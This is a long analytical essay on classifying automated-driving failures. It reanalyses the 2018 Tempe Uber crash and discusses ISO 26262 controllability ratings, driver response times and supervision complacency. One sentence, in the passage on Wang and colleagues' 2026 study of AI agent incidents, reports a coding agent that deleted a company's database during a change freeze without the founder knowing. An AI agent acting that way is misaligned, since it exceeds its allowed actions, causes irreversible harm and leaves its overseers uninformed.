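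These entries are compatible because each describes a different aspect of the same miss. The 2025 taxonomy shows why the analyst must also specify which moment is being classified. Before the lane change, the event is Type 5 because the car ahead hides the stopped vehicle, an external constraint. Afterwards, it is Type 6 because the camera has a clear view of the vehicle but the software misreads it. The remedies also differ, since a longer following distance helps when the vehicle is hidden and better recognition helps when it is visible.

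For an engineer, the most useful record combines a triggering condition, a wrong output and the resulting behaviour, such as "a lane change reveals a stopped vehicle 90 metres ahead; the network labels it as road; the car does not brake (A1)". A tester can build a test from that record, but not from "robustness issue", which is true but doesn't specify any conditions to reproduce.

### When one network does everything

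Calling the miss a perception failure assumes that perception is a separate part of the software. In a modular design, one component produces a list of objects, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path. Engineers can log each component's output and look for the first error. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands, and may never produce a list of objects.

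If such a network drove the car in event (a), the record would show a clear image of a stopped vehicle and no braking. The network might have failed to distinguish the vehicle from the road, treated it as about to move off, or learned from human drivers who usually changed lane in this situation instead of braking. These would be failures of perception, prediction and planning, respectively, in a modular car, but here they are guesses about the inside of the network that all fit the same recording.

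An end-to-end design weakens some of these schemes more than others. The six software categories that Khan and colleagues use would lose much of their meaning, and a company that switched to such a design might appear to have eliminated its prediction failures because it could no longer identify them. In ISO's terms, the element's wrong output and the car's hazardous behaviour become almost the same thing, so the analyst loses a step in the chain. The triggering condition and the unsafe control action still apply, because an observer can establish both from outside the network.

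The 2025 taxonomy loses less than the disengagement categories because it already groups perception and planning together. Its distinction between external and internal constraints still works because anyone with the camera recording can check whether the vehicle was visible. The hazard contribution modes still apply in principle, but accuracy becomes harder to define because several paths through traffic may be acceptable, whereas a lane line has one true position. If accuracy is measured against what human drivers did, a network could imitate them closely and still be unsafe.

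Developers can train an end-to-end network to output detected objects as well as a path, which restores something like the old log of detected objects. But the two outputs may disagree. For example, the dashboard could display a stopped vehicle while the planned path runs through it. This wouldn't mean that perception had worked and planning had failed, because the path may depend on different information inside the network.

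A better approach is to edit the recording of event (a) and run it again. Engineers could remove the stopped vehicle, make it visible two seconds earlier, switch on its hazard lights, or have it roll forward slowly. If removing the vehicle doesn't change the planned path, the network was not responding to it. If the car brakes when the vehicle is visible for longer, the short viewing time is part of the triggering condition. The results give engineers a set of conditions in which the car fails to brake, which they can use to write requirements and choose training data. They don't identify a faulty module, and they depend on the edited images being realistic enough for the network to respond to them as it would to real ones.

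## Reconciling the two kinds of classification

An investigator who has coded both halves of event (a) has two sets of labels: a decision error by the driver, caused by an inaccurate expectation, and a performance insufficiency in the software, which led to an inaccurate object detection. Each label is defensible, but they come from traditions that developed separately, and the investigator still has to work out whether they describe two causes or the same cause twice, and who should act on them.

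### The two traditions side by side

| | Human-centred accident models | AI failure taxonomies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of analysis | A person's act or decision, and the conditions around it | Varies: a component's output, a reported incident or a condition on the road |
| What counts as failure | An act that did not fit the situation or that broke a rule | An output that is wrong or unsafe, or a product that does not work as its maker claimed |
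| Where the search for causes stops | With management, regulators or government | Usually with the training data, the specification or the design |
| Who has to act | Employers, trainers and regulators | Developers and testers |

Analysts of human error usually treat the software as part of the driver's surroundings, and analysts of AI failure usually treat the driver as part of the driving conditions. Exceptions include Raji and colleagues, who count overstated capabilities as an AI failure, and the military edition of HFACS, the classification of human error, which has a code for automation that creates a hazard.

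The traditions overlap most clearly in the idea of a wrong process model. In event (a), the driver believes that the car will brake, and the software estimates that the lane is empty. An STPA analyst can describe both errors in the same terms, but a driver may correct the belief after a single fright, while the software will repeat its error in every car that runs the same version until engineers change it.

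The two classifications also overlap on organisational causes. If managers release the assistant without training it on images of scenes like event (a), an HFACS analyst would code this as an organisational influence, and an AI analyst would probably code it as "distributional bias". Both analysts are describing the same decision, so it should count once.

### The crash in Tempe

A real crash makes the conflicts easier to test. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving prototype killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The facts here come from the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber meant the prototype to drive itself on mapped routes, so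 it was not driver assistance. But its operator had to watch the road and step in when needed, much like a driver using the hands-off motorway assistant.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between "other", vehicle and bicycle; predicts that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
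| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down, then looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |
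| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The software never detected that Herzberg was crossing the road. Whenever it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path from her movement. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

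Uber called the one-second hold on braking "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the hold, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would avoid the collision. If not, it sounded an alert, slowed gently and relied on the operator.

Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking were off. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's software, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber overcame the incompatibility and made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own software was driving.

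### Known limits and failures

SAE International excludes momentary lapses at Levels 1 and 2 from its definition of a system failure. A 2024 adaptation of an industrial taxonomy to driving defines a failure as an event in which, for a sustained time, the system no longer performs the driving task at full capacity. This definition deliberately includes design limits.

Neither approach handles Tempe well. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, so a definition based on faults would record nothing on the machine's side. In the broader definition, "full capacity" is hard to apply. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so it may have been performing as well as it could. Event (a) may also not count as "sustained", because it lasts only about 3 seconds.

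The dispute is partly about what "failure" means, but the definition affects what companies report. A company that counts only faults as failures can truthfully report none after a fatal crash. An analyst can avoid this by recording separately whether anything was broken, whether the software behaved as specified, and whether its behaviour created a hazard. In the case of the braking hold in Tempe, nothing was broken and the software behaved as specified, but its behaviour created a hazard. An engineer can see from these answers that the specification needs to change, however "failure" is defined.

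### Unanswered takeover requests

If a car asks the driver to take over and the driver doesn't, someone classifying human failures may record a delayed action, while someone classifying AI failures may record nothing because the request system worked. In *Human Drivers and Automated Vehicles Team Up*, Chajmowicz, van Elslande and colleagues (2024) list a driver who "cannot handle when requested to take over" among the human failures. They warn against confusing causes with responsibility, and their method records separately why the person failed, but "cannot" may mean that no driver could have taken over in that situation.

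The time available to respond usually determines whether an event should be attributed to the design or the driver. Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. In event (b), the silent loss of lane centring in a bend, even a clear alarm at the moment the steering stopped would not have been enough. The car would have reached the lane line before a driver who needs 2 seconds to respond could grip the wheel, so the flaw is in the design. If the alarm came 10 seconds earlier and nearly every driver in a test responded in time, the analyst would have good reason to ask what was different about this driver.

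Many cases will fall in between. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alarm leaves 3 seconds and that 70% of attentive drivers respond within that time. The driver who crashed was slower than most, but the designer had accepted a warning that would come too late for 3 in 10 attentive drivers. Both descriptions are true, and reporting the 70% figure is more useful than choosing one of them. If nobody has tested the alarm, the analyst should say so and leave the question open.

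### One word for two processes

Chajmowicz and colleagues use mostly the same names for the functions of human and automated drivers. Diagnosis, prediction and execution apply to both, but the first function is called "perception" for people and "detection" for software. Chajmowicz and colleagues see the common terms as an advantage, since both kinds of driver have to perform these functions, though with different tools. Shared names help an analyst find comparable cases, but they can also lead the analyst to assume similarities that don't exist.

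In the Tempe crash, "perception failure" could describe both the operator and the software, but the term hides how their failures differed. The operator was not looking. The software detected Herzberg more than 5 seconds before the crash and kept tracking an object, but it discarded the object's tracking history each time it changed the object's label. A person who can't tell whether a distant shape is a cyclist or a pedestrian still sees one thing moving across the road. The term also hides the remedy, which Uber adopted after the crash, of keeping the tracking history when the label changes.

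The stages can be hard to separate even for specialists. Chajmowicz and colleagues first write that the Tesla's automation in the 2018 Mountain View crash failed to plan a safe trajectory, but then code the failure as poor assessment of the road layout, which is a failure of diagnosis. Either classification could be right. An analyst would do better to record the mechanism, such as "discarded the tracking history when the label changed", and add the name of the function only to help with searching.

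### Schemes that cover both sides

In 2023, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three classes of automation failure, mainly for industry. The 2024 adaptation links each class to a type of cause, whether the driver gets a warning, and who is responsible.

| Class | Original meaning | Version for driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary automation failure | One component fails in isolation | A limit of the system, with a warning |
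| Systemic automation failure | Components, functions or logic interact badly | A malfunction, without a warning |
| Human–automation interaction breakdown | The design does not match how people function | Possibly a limit, with or without a warning, caused by both system and human |

The version for driving groups together factors that vary independently, such as whether the system malfunctions or reaches a limit, and whether there is a warning. Event (a) involves a limit without a warning. A camera that breaks and triggers a message is a malfunction with a warning. Neither case fits either of the first two rows, though an analyst might put event (a) in the third because the driver contributed.

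For example, the adaptation treats it as a limit when bad weather hides lane markings and the car asks the driver to take over, but as a malfunction when poor markings cause the car to steer off course. Under ISO 21448, bad weather and faded paint would both be triggering conditions that expose a functional insufficiency. Calling the second event a malfunction might lead an engineer to look for a broken part that doesn't exist.

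The adaptation also holds that a better interface cannot prevent or reduce the harm from silent failures, because a car cannot warn of something it has not detected. It recommends training instead. The claim about interfaces is too strong, because a display of the objects the car has detected could help a driver notice that a stopped vehicle is missing, although checking the display takes the driver's eyes off the road. It is still worth recording, in a separate field, whether the driver received a warning.

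Chajmowicz and colleagues' paired grids separate the two test events better. One grid covers human drivers and the other automated drivers, and both distinguish a functional failure from the factors that explain it.

| | Event (a) | Event (b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human failure | Expects the automation to do something it cannot do | Unaware of the automation's status |
| Possible explanation | Overconfidence in the automation | Poor understanding of the display |
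| Automation failure | Poor identification of an obstacle | Unable to perform the driving task |
| Possible explanation | Defective training data | Sensor malfunction or poor road markings |

An analyst should not adopt one of the grids' rules. Chajmowicz and colleagues hold that the human should supervise the automation at every level below 5, and that not doing so is a human failure. But a Level 3 user need not supervise while the car drives within its domain, and may read a book instead. Applied literally, the rule would make this a human failure, even though the maker promised that the user could do it.

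Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US road safety agency, extends Reason's Swiss cheese model to software. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that automation moves human error in crashes from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, when people write the code, rather than removing it. These errors lie dormant, like Reason's latent conditions. She also describes AI hazards such as failures that developers did not predict, poor decisions under uncertainty, outdated models, and effects on the wider system, such as stopped robotaxis blocking fire crews. Her "Embedded AI Swiss Cheese Model", from *Are we there yet?*, likewise treats automated vehicle safety as a property of a whole system.

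This helps with event (a), because it leads the analyst from the driver's late braking to decisions that developers made months earlier. But "human error in coding" can mislead in the same way as "driver error". No line of code makes the network ignore stopped vehicles, and the developers may have followed good practice and still not thought of that scene. An analyst who stops at "coding error" shifts the blame from the driver to the developers without learning why the gap went unnoticed.

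The newest scheme covers software agents that act on a user's behalf. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 failure modes. They grouped the modes by when the interaction broke down: during normal use, after something had gone wrong, or over a longer period. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards.

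Wang and colleagues distinguished modes partly by what the user could have done, which is why they split "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure." They also coded autonomy by the role people actually had when the failure occurred, whereas SAE International assigns the driver's role by design intent. The driver of the hands-off assistant mostly observes the automation, which Wang and colleagues would class as high autonomy, although SAE International places the car at Level 2. A crash record should include both the driver's actual role and the SAE level, because the difference between them is often what went wrong.

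All 12 modes occurred at both low and high autonomy, but their form differed, including how far the harm spread and whether anyone could undo it. The totals do not show how common each mode is. When the researchers checked 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, about 230 of the 2,775 passed-over records would belong, which is about a third of the number they analysed. Public reports also describe the interaction inconsistently. An agent's user often has minutes to respond, whereas a driver has a second. The part of this classification that is useful for driving is its set of questions about what the person could know, see, stop and undo.

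### Three explanations of one crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

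In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reanalysed the crash using 48 official, company and press reports. He sorted the sources of risk into five domains, whose initials spell the framework's name, SOTEC: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to learn) and cultural. Each domain contains four or five patterns, such as "hazard masking", in which the technology hides or disguises a danger.

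*From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management* (Appicharla, 2025) combines the Swiss cheese model with the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT). MORT is a fault tree that an analyst uses to check whether each safeguard and management task was "less than adequate". In MORT, an accident is harmful energy, here that of a moving car, reaching a vulnerable person through inadequate barriers. Appicharla drew nine lessons and traced most of them to biases in judgement.

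| Fact | NTSB | Macrae | Appicharla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator was not watching | Probable cause | A result of relying on constant human vigilance | Real, but analysts overestimate its importance |
| The software did not predict Herzberg's path | A limitation that Uber did not manage adequately | Hazard masking and a cascade of failures | A failure of the neural network that the NTSB should have established as a cause |
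| The software could not brake in time | A design that increased the risk | Safety capabilities constrained to improve other performance | Designers left the operator to make up for what the automation could not do |
| Uber lacked a system for managing safety | Part of an inadequate safety culture | Gaps in governance and expertise, with commercial pressure | Poor engineering processes and biased decisions |
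| Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk | Contributing factor | A familiar event from which Uber had not learned enough | An unsafe act, at a place where the central reservation looked like a path |

The three analyses agree on most of the facts and differ mainly in how they weigh them. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Volvo's simulation supports a similar claim about its emergency braking. If either safeguard would probably have saved Herzberg, the evidence does not single out the operator's distraction as the one probable cause. The NTSB states that it does not assign blame, but many readers will remember only the cause it lists first.

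The NTSB explained what happened each time the label changed but not why the software kept changing it. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, rightly points out this gap and objects that investigators did not ask Uber whether the training data was to blame. His own study cannot fill the gap because it relies on published material. He acknowledges that accident studies depend on what investigators could obtain, and that hindsight leads people to blame folly when the real problem was ignorance. That warning also applies to his lessons, as when he attributes the design to "omission bias" without evidence of what the designers considered or rejected.

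Macrae looks further into the company than the NTSB does. He cites press reports that Uber set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride and removed emergency braking from the software a few days later. If the reports are accurate, they explain a design choice that the timeline only records. But much of his material on the company comes from contested press accounts, and he calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single crash.

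### One cause counted several times

Macrae's tables also show how easily one fact can fall under several patterns. Action suppression appears in his examples for four patterns in three domains, because it let the danger grow, formed part of a cascade, happened without an alert to the operator and muted the car's response to a hazard. Uber's decision to cut the number of operators in each car from two to one appears under three patterns, because it weakened supervision, reduced what the company could learn and was reportedly part of a push for more test miles.

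This is reasonable in a framework meant to show connections, and Macrae says that his domains overlap. But counting the labels would be a mistake, because a database that did so would record seven causes for two decisions by Uber, and crashes with more press coverage would appear to have more causes.

Giving a fact four labels can also make it look more important than it was. Removing the hold alone would probably have changed little. The software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed more than a second to reach its limit of 7. Without the hold, it would still have classified the collision as unavoidable, so it would only have sounded the alert a second earlier and slowed the car gently. The operator looked up at about that time anyway. Keeping the tracking history, however, could have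 given the car several more seconds.

### A coding procedure

The following procedure keeps what is useful in both traditions. The analyst assigns labels late, because an early label tends to determine what they look for next.

1. **Record the interaction.** Write a timeline with one column for the person and one for the automation. Note what each did, what each could detect about the other, and what the person could still stop or undo at each moment.
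2. **Describe both contributions.** State the unsafe control action on each side and the reason for it, in words that describe the mechanism. For event (a), these would be "does not brake because the network labels the vehicle as road" and "brakes late because the car has braked for every earlier vehicle". Then add what the manufacturer did to shape either one.
3. **Give each fact one entry.** Attach labels from as many schemes as are useful, but count the entries and never the labels.
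4. **Test each fact.** Ask whether the crash would probably have happened without it, and say whether the answer comes from data, a simulation or judgement. Mark anything that nobody examined as "not investigated".
5. **Keep disagreements.** Have two people code the facts separately, one with a background in human factors and one in software if possible. Where they differ, print both answers and the evidence that could decide between them.

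Part of the record for Tempe might look like this:

| Fact | Without it | Open disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator looked down for about 5 of the last 6 seconds | Crash probably avoided or less severe, in the NTSB's judgement | Whether this was the main cause or a predictable result of the job |
| The software lost the tracking history with each new label | Earlier prediction likely; nobody has published how much earlier | Whether the changing labels had a separate cause in the training data |
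| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Crash avoided in 17 of 20 simulations | How far real sensors would have matched the ideal ones in the simulation |
| The software held back braking for one second | Probably little change, by the calculation above | Whether an earlier alert would have helped the operator |

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Uber's training data might explain the changing labels, and a track test could check Volvo's simulation. The dispute over the operator is different because the NTSB and Appicharla already agree on what she did. They disagree about how much weight to give a lapse that Uber could have expected from almost anyone in that seat. A coder who must give the lapse a single code will hide that judgement, and anyone who later adds up the codes will mistake it for a measurement.

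## Rating risk when the driver is the safeguard

Crash investigators can leave open how much a driver's lapse mattered, but engineers designing a car have to judge in advance how well drivers will cope with a fault, because the effort they put into preventing it depends on that judgment. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, has a rating procedure for this. Its treatment of the driver dates from the early 1990s, when drivers steered the car themselves.

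### From three classes to one letter

Engineers take each hazard, list the situations in which it might arise, and judge three things about each one. The lane-centring study by Becker and colleagues for NHTSA sets out the standard's classes:

- **Severity** is the harm a crash would do, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries that people may not survive).
- **Exposure** is the likelihood of being in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability). The study put situations that fill more than 10% of operating time in E4.
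- **Controllability** is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (the lowest) to D (the highest). Below A comes QM, for "quality management", where a company's normal quality procedures are enough. These are the results for S3:

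| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

In the standard's full table, which also covers S1 and S2, the rating depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. If a driver can easily control a hazard, its rating therefore drops by up to two letters.

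Monkhouse points out that engineers use the ASIL first to describe the risk of a hazardous event and later to set how rigorous the design work must be. She also notes that designers can rarely change the severity of a crash or the exposure to a situation, so their safety measures usually make the hazard easier to control. If the remaining risk then rates as QM, the industry accepts it.

The idea of controllability came from DRIVE, a European research programme that used five categories, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable". A later project, CAST, simulated some of the hazards and found that the results correlated with engineers' desk assessments. Ratings still rely heavily on judgement. Monkhouse considers this reliance workable for an industry whose products changed slowly and whose controls stayed much the same for a century, but she doubts that it suits cars that do part of the driving.

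According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the standard's C2 rating means that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. Engineers customarily read C1 as at least 99% and C3 as less than 90%.

### Event (b) with two different drivers

In event (b), lane centring cuts out without warning in a bend at 108 km/h, say because of a camera fault. Leaving the lane at that speed can kill, so the severity is S3. A motorway assistant is used mostly at such speeds, so the exposure is E4.

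A driver with both hands on the wheel feels the lane centring cut out and holds the car in the bend. This is rated C1, and 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 gives ASIL B. A driver who is reading a message cannot do this, so the rating is C3, and 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 gives ASIL D. Both results match the table above and the ratings NHTSA published for an unexpected loss of lane centring at Level 2, which are B if the design ensures that the driver stays engaged and D if it does not.

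The fault, road and car are the same in both ratings. A manufacturer who claims B is therefore relying on its driver monitoring, and needs evidence that the monitoring works.

The hands-off assistant doesn't fit either case well. Its driver may be watching the road with both hands in their lap. The car reaches the line in 1.4 seconds, so a driver who needs 2 seconds to grip the wheel is too late to keep it in its lane, which makes C1 hard to defend. To claim C1, and therefore ASIL B, the manufacturer would have to show that nearly all attentive drivers can grip the wheel and correct the steering well within 1.4 seconds. C2 would give ASIL C, and C3 would give ASIL D.

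A driver's attention helps more with some faults than with others. NHTSA's study rated excessive steering by the automation ASIL D even when the driver was engaged, including at Level 1. Presumably a car that suddenly steers too hard can leave its lane before the driver can react.

### Why the scheme covers malfunctions only

If worn lane markings keep lane centring from tracking the lane in the same bend, the car drifts in the same way and the driver has the same time to react. But nothing has malfunctioned, so the hazard falls outside ISO 26262 and gets no ASIL.

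One reason for this limit is that the ASIL sets how thoroughly engineers must guard against broken hardware and mistakes in development. They could build the computer and software in event (a) to ASIL D, and the perception network would still classify the stopped vehicle as road, because it would be running exactly as built.

Exposure is also hard to rate. A camera is about as likely to break in a bend as on a straight, so engineers can rate the road situation separately from the fault. In event (a), however, the road situation triggers the error, so the exposure rating for the same crash can depend on how the analyst words the situation. An analyst who describes it as "following another car on a motorway" would choose E4, which with S3 and C3 gives D. One who describes it as "the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped vehicle 90 metres away" might choose E1, which gives A.

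Monkhouse and colleagues report that ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, suggests borrowing the risk scheme from ISO 26262. They warn that the reasoning becomes more complex when the outcome depends on the surroundings and on how the driver and automation share the task. An analyst could keep the severity and controllability classes, drop the ASIL letter, and use road data to estimate how often the triggering condition occurs.

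### The time available in event (a)

Earlier calculations for event (a) assumed hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. At 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for an imperfect road, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, to stop. The stopped vehicle comes into view at 90 metres, which leaves 26 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, before the driver must be braking.

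| Driver starts braking after | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 seconds | Stops about 5 metres short |
| 1 second | Hits the vehicle at 28 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | Hits it at 59 km/h |
| 2 seconds | Hits it at 79 km/h |

The table also shows a weakness in rating severity and controllability separately. A driver who brakes after 1 second still crashes, but the crash is far less likely to be fatal.

A driver can respond in 0.9 seconds only if three steps fit into that time: evaluating the event, choosing an action and carrying it out. This division comes from Hollnagel and Woods, whose work Monkhouse draws on. In event (a), the evaluation includes working out that the car is not going to brake.

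Published driver response times vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. NHTSA's analysts cited a study of lane departure warnings in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a sound or vibration. That reaction does not require the driver to understand the traffic. The analysts also cited research that put the time before a driver's attention returns to the road at around 10 seconds.

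In other simulator experiments, people took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving than when they drove manually. Even a 0.8-second delay would leave the driver in event (a) less than a tenth of a second for everything else.

In the Tempe crash, the operator braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up. The same delay in event (a) would lead to a collision at 68 km/h. One distracted operator cannot represent all drivers, but her response was not unusually slow compared with the simulator results.

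When the car announces a failure with a takeover request, the driver knows that something is wrong, but in a silent failure the driver has to notice the problem first. A takeover time measured from a request leaves out the time this takes, so an analyst can use it for a broken camera that sets off a chime but not for a vehicle that the software has missed.

The 0.7-second figure needs similar care in event (b), where the car drifts only about 22 centimetres in that time. The figure comes from a study of lane departure warning, which does not steer, so the drivers presumably had their hands on the wheel. They also had an alert to respond to.

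Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested how much takeovers depend on the kind of hazard. In a driving simulator, each participant met a pedestrian and a crash scene under three conditions: with no other task, while holding a conversation, and while doing a memory task. The kind of hazard affected how people controlled the car more than the extra tasks did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while crash scenes led to faster and steadier responses.

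The stopped vehicle in event (a) is more like the crash scene, which is mildly encouraging. The small effect of the extra tasks is less encouraging because, unlike reading a message, conversation and memory tasks don't require drivers to look away from the road. The study is also a reason for analysts not to use a single takeover time for every hazard.

### Why the error rates cannot be multiplied as if independent

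Multiplying the automation's error rate by the driver's gives a simple but possibly misleading estimate of the risk. For example, using invented figures, if the automation makes a dangerous error once per 10,000 km and the driver fails to catch 1 in 100 of these errors, the estimate is one crash per million km.

Engineers then improve the software until it errs only once per 100,000 km. If the driver still missed 1 in 100 errors, there would be one crash per 10 million km. But if drivers who rarely see an error came to miss 1 in 5, there would be one crash per 500,000 km. That is twice the crash rate before the improvement, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors.

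The crash rate is λ × m, where λ is the number of errors the automation makes per kilometre and m is the share of those errors that the driver misses. This formula is correct as long as m is measured in drivers who are used to this automation and face the errors it actually makes. It is a mistake to measure m under other conditions and treat it as a constant.

When λ falls tenfold, the car becomes safer only if m rises less than tenfold, which in this example means to less than 1 in 10. The highest possible value of m is 1, when drivers miss every error. The automation would then have to improve a hundredfold, to one error per million km, to match the original crash rate.

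Driver and automation can also fail together because the same conditions are hard for both. Suppose that 10% of encounters with stopped vehicles happen in low sun, again with invented figures:

| | Low sun | Other light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of encounters | 10% | 90% |
| Automation misses the vehicle | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Driver misses it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Averaged over all encounters, the automation misses about 0.11% of the vehicles and the driver about 1.1%. Multiplying these averages gives 12 joint misses per million encounters. Calculating joint misses separately for each kind of light gives 100, nearly all of them in low sun. Multiplying the averages therefore underestimates joint misses by a factor of about eight, even though the averages are correct and the driver and automation err independently within each kind of light. An analyst can reduce this error by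 splitting the data by conditions before multiplying, but only for conditions that were recorded.

### Koopman and Osyk's model of supervision

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, examined the same problem for test drivers. They argue that a credible safety case must show that the driver is alert enough to respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the automation fails in a way that a human can supervise. The last requirement is unusual because it means that a low failure rate does not always strengthen the safety case.

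In their model, the supervisor's ability varies with the automation's failure rate. Automation that would leave the road every few seconds without intervention should not be on a public road. If it fails every few minutes, the supervisor has good reason to stay alert, and the main dangers are a clumsy response and eventual tiredness. The worst stage comes next, when failures are rare enough for attention to lapse but common enough to cause crashes. After that, the automation fails so seldom, or detects its own failures so well, that even a fairly disengaged supervisor is enough.

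A company should therefore tighten its supervision as its software moves from immature to moderately good, though the temptation is to relax it. Koopman and Osyk wrote about test vehicles but suggested that a similar analysis could apply to production cars with capable automation. The motorway assistant could easily be at the worst stage, since it works for hours at a time and still misses some stopped vehicles.

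The model's curves are hypothetical, so evidence for the decline has to come from elsewhere. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes research on "complacency", in which people miss more of the automation's failures as its reliability rises. It also cites a survey in which more than half of leading airline captains considered complacency the main cause of aviation accidents, though this is only their opinion. Drivers in the month-long Massachusetts field trial also supervised less by the end, but their cars had not become more reliable, so the trial shows an effect of experience rather than of the error rate.

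*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) repeats the argument in its case for monitoring test drivers, so the claim's appearance in both papers does not amount to two findings.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Crashes increase only if the share of errors that drivers miss rises by a larger factor than the automation's errors fall, and none of these sources shows that this happens on the road. The invented example assumed a steep decline in drivers' performance, with the share missed rising twentyfold while errors fell tenfold. Better automation may also change the kind of error that remains. If engineers turn silent failures into announced ones, drivers may catch a larger share even though they see fewer. But if engineers fix the easy scenes first, the remaining errors may be harder for people to catch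 too. Crash rates in use would reflect the net effect, but they are difficult to compare fairly.

The viewpoint in Communications of the ACM goes further and claims that nearly 70 years of research is evidence against relying on human supervision in complex, safety-critical settings unless designers explicitly consider how human and machine depend on each other. This condition allows for a supervised car whose designers have studied that dependence, but an ISO 26262 rating does not require them to study it.

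A controllability rating can even become wrong because engineers acted on it. They might rate the loss of lane centring as C1, because drivers cope well with it, and develop the feature to ASIL B. If they succeed, dropouts become rare. Drivers then stop expecting them and cope less well, until the hazard belongs in C3 and the feature should have met ASIL D. The engineers made no mistake at the time, and they would discover the problem only by checking controllability again after drivers had used the finished product for a while.

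### What a controllability trial proves

A manufacturer can test controllability by exposing drivers to a failure, on a track or in a simulator, and counting how many avoid harm. If the true share of drivers who can avoid harm is p, the chance that all n drivers in a trial do so is pⁿ. If all n avoid harm, the manufacturer can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.05^(1/n), the value at which pⁿ equals 0.05.

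For 20 successes out of 20, this gives p = 0.86. The trial supports the claim that at least 86% of drivers can cope, which falls short even of the 90% for C2. Stronger claims need more drivers, and a single failure raises the number considerably:

| Share of drivers who can cope, at 95% confidence | Drivers needed with no failures | Drivers needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 86% | 20 | 32 |
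| At least 90% (C2) | 29 | 46 |
| At least 99% (C1) | 299 | 473 |

A design can also get a perfect score in a small trial by chance. If only 90% of drivers can control a design, there is a 12% chance that all 20 drivers in a trial will control it, so a company that tested eight such designs could expect one of them to pass. Even a design that 99% of drivers can control would fail the same test 18% of the time.

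Small trials are much better at disproving a claim than at confirming it. If 99% of drivers could cope, three or more of 20 would fail in only about one in 1,000 trials. A team that sees three failures can therefore drop C1 without recruiting another 279 people.

The arithmetic also depends on each result being independent and on the drivers resembling future customers. Testing 20 people 15 times each is not equivalent to testing 300 drivers, because after the first failure they will expect the next. Even the first failure may not surprise someone who has come to a test track to try out a new car. To measure the effect that Koopman and Osyk describe, the manufacturer would need people who had already used the assistant for weeks, and it could surprise each of them only once.

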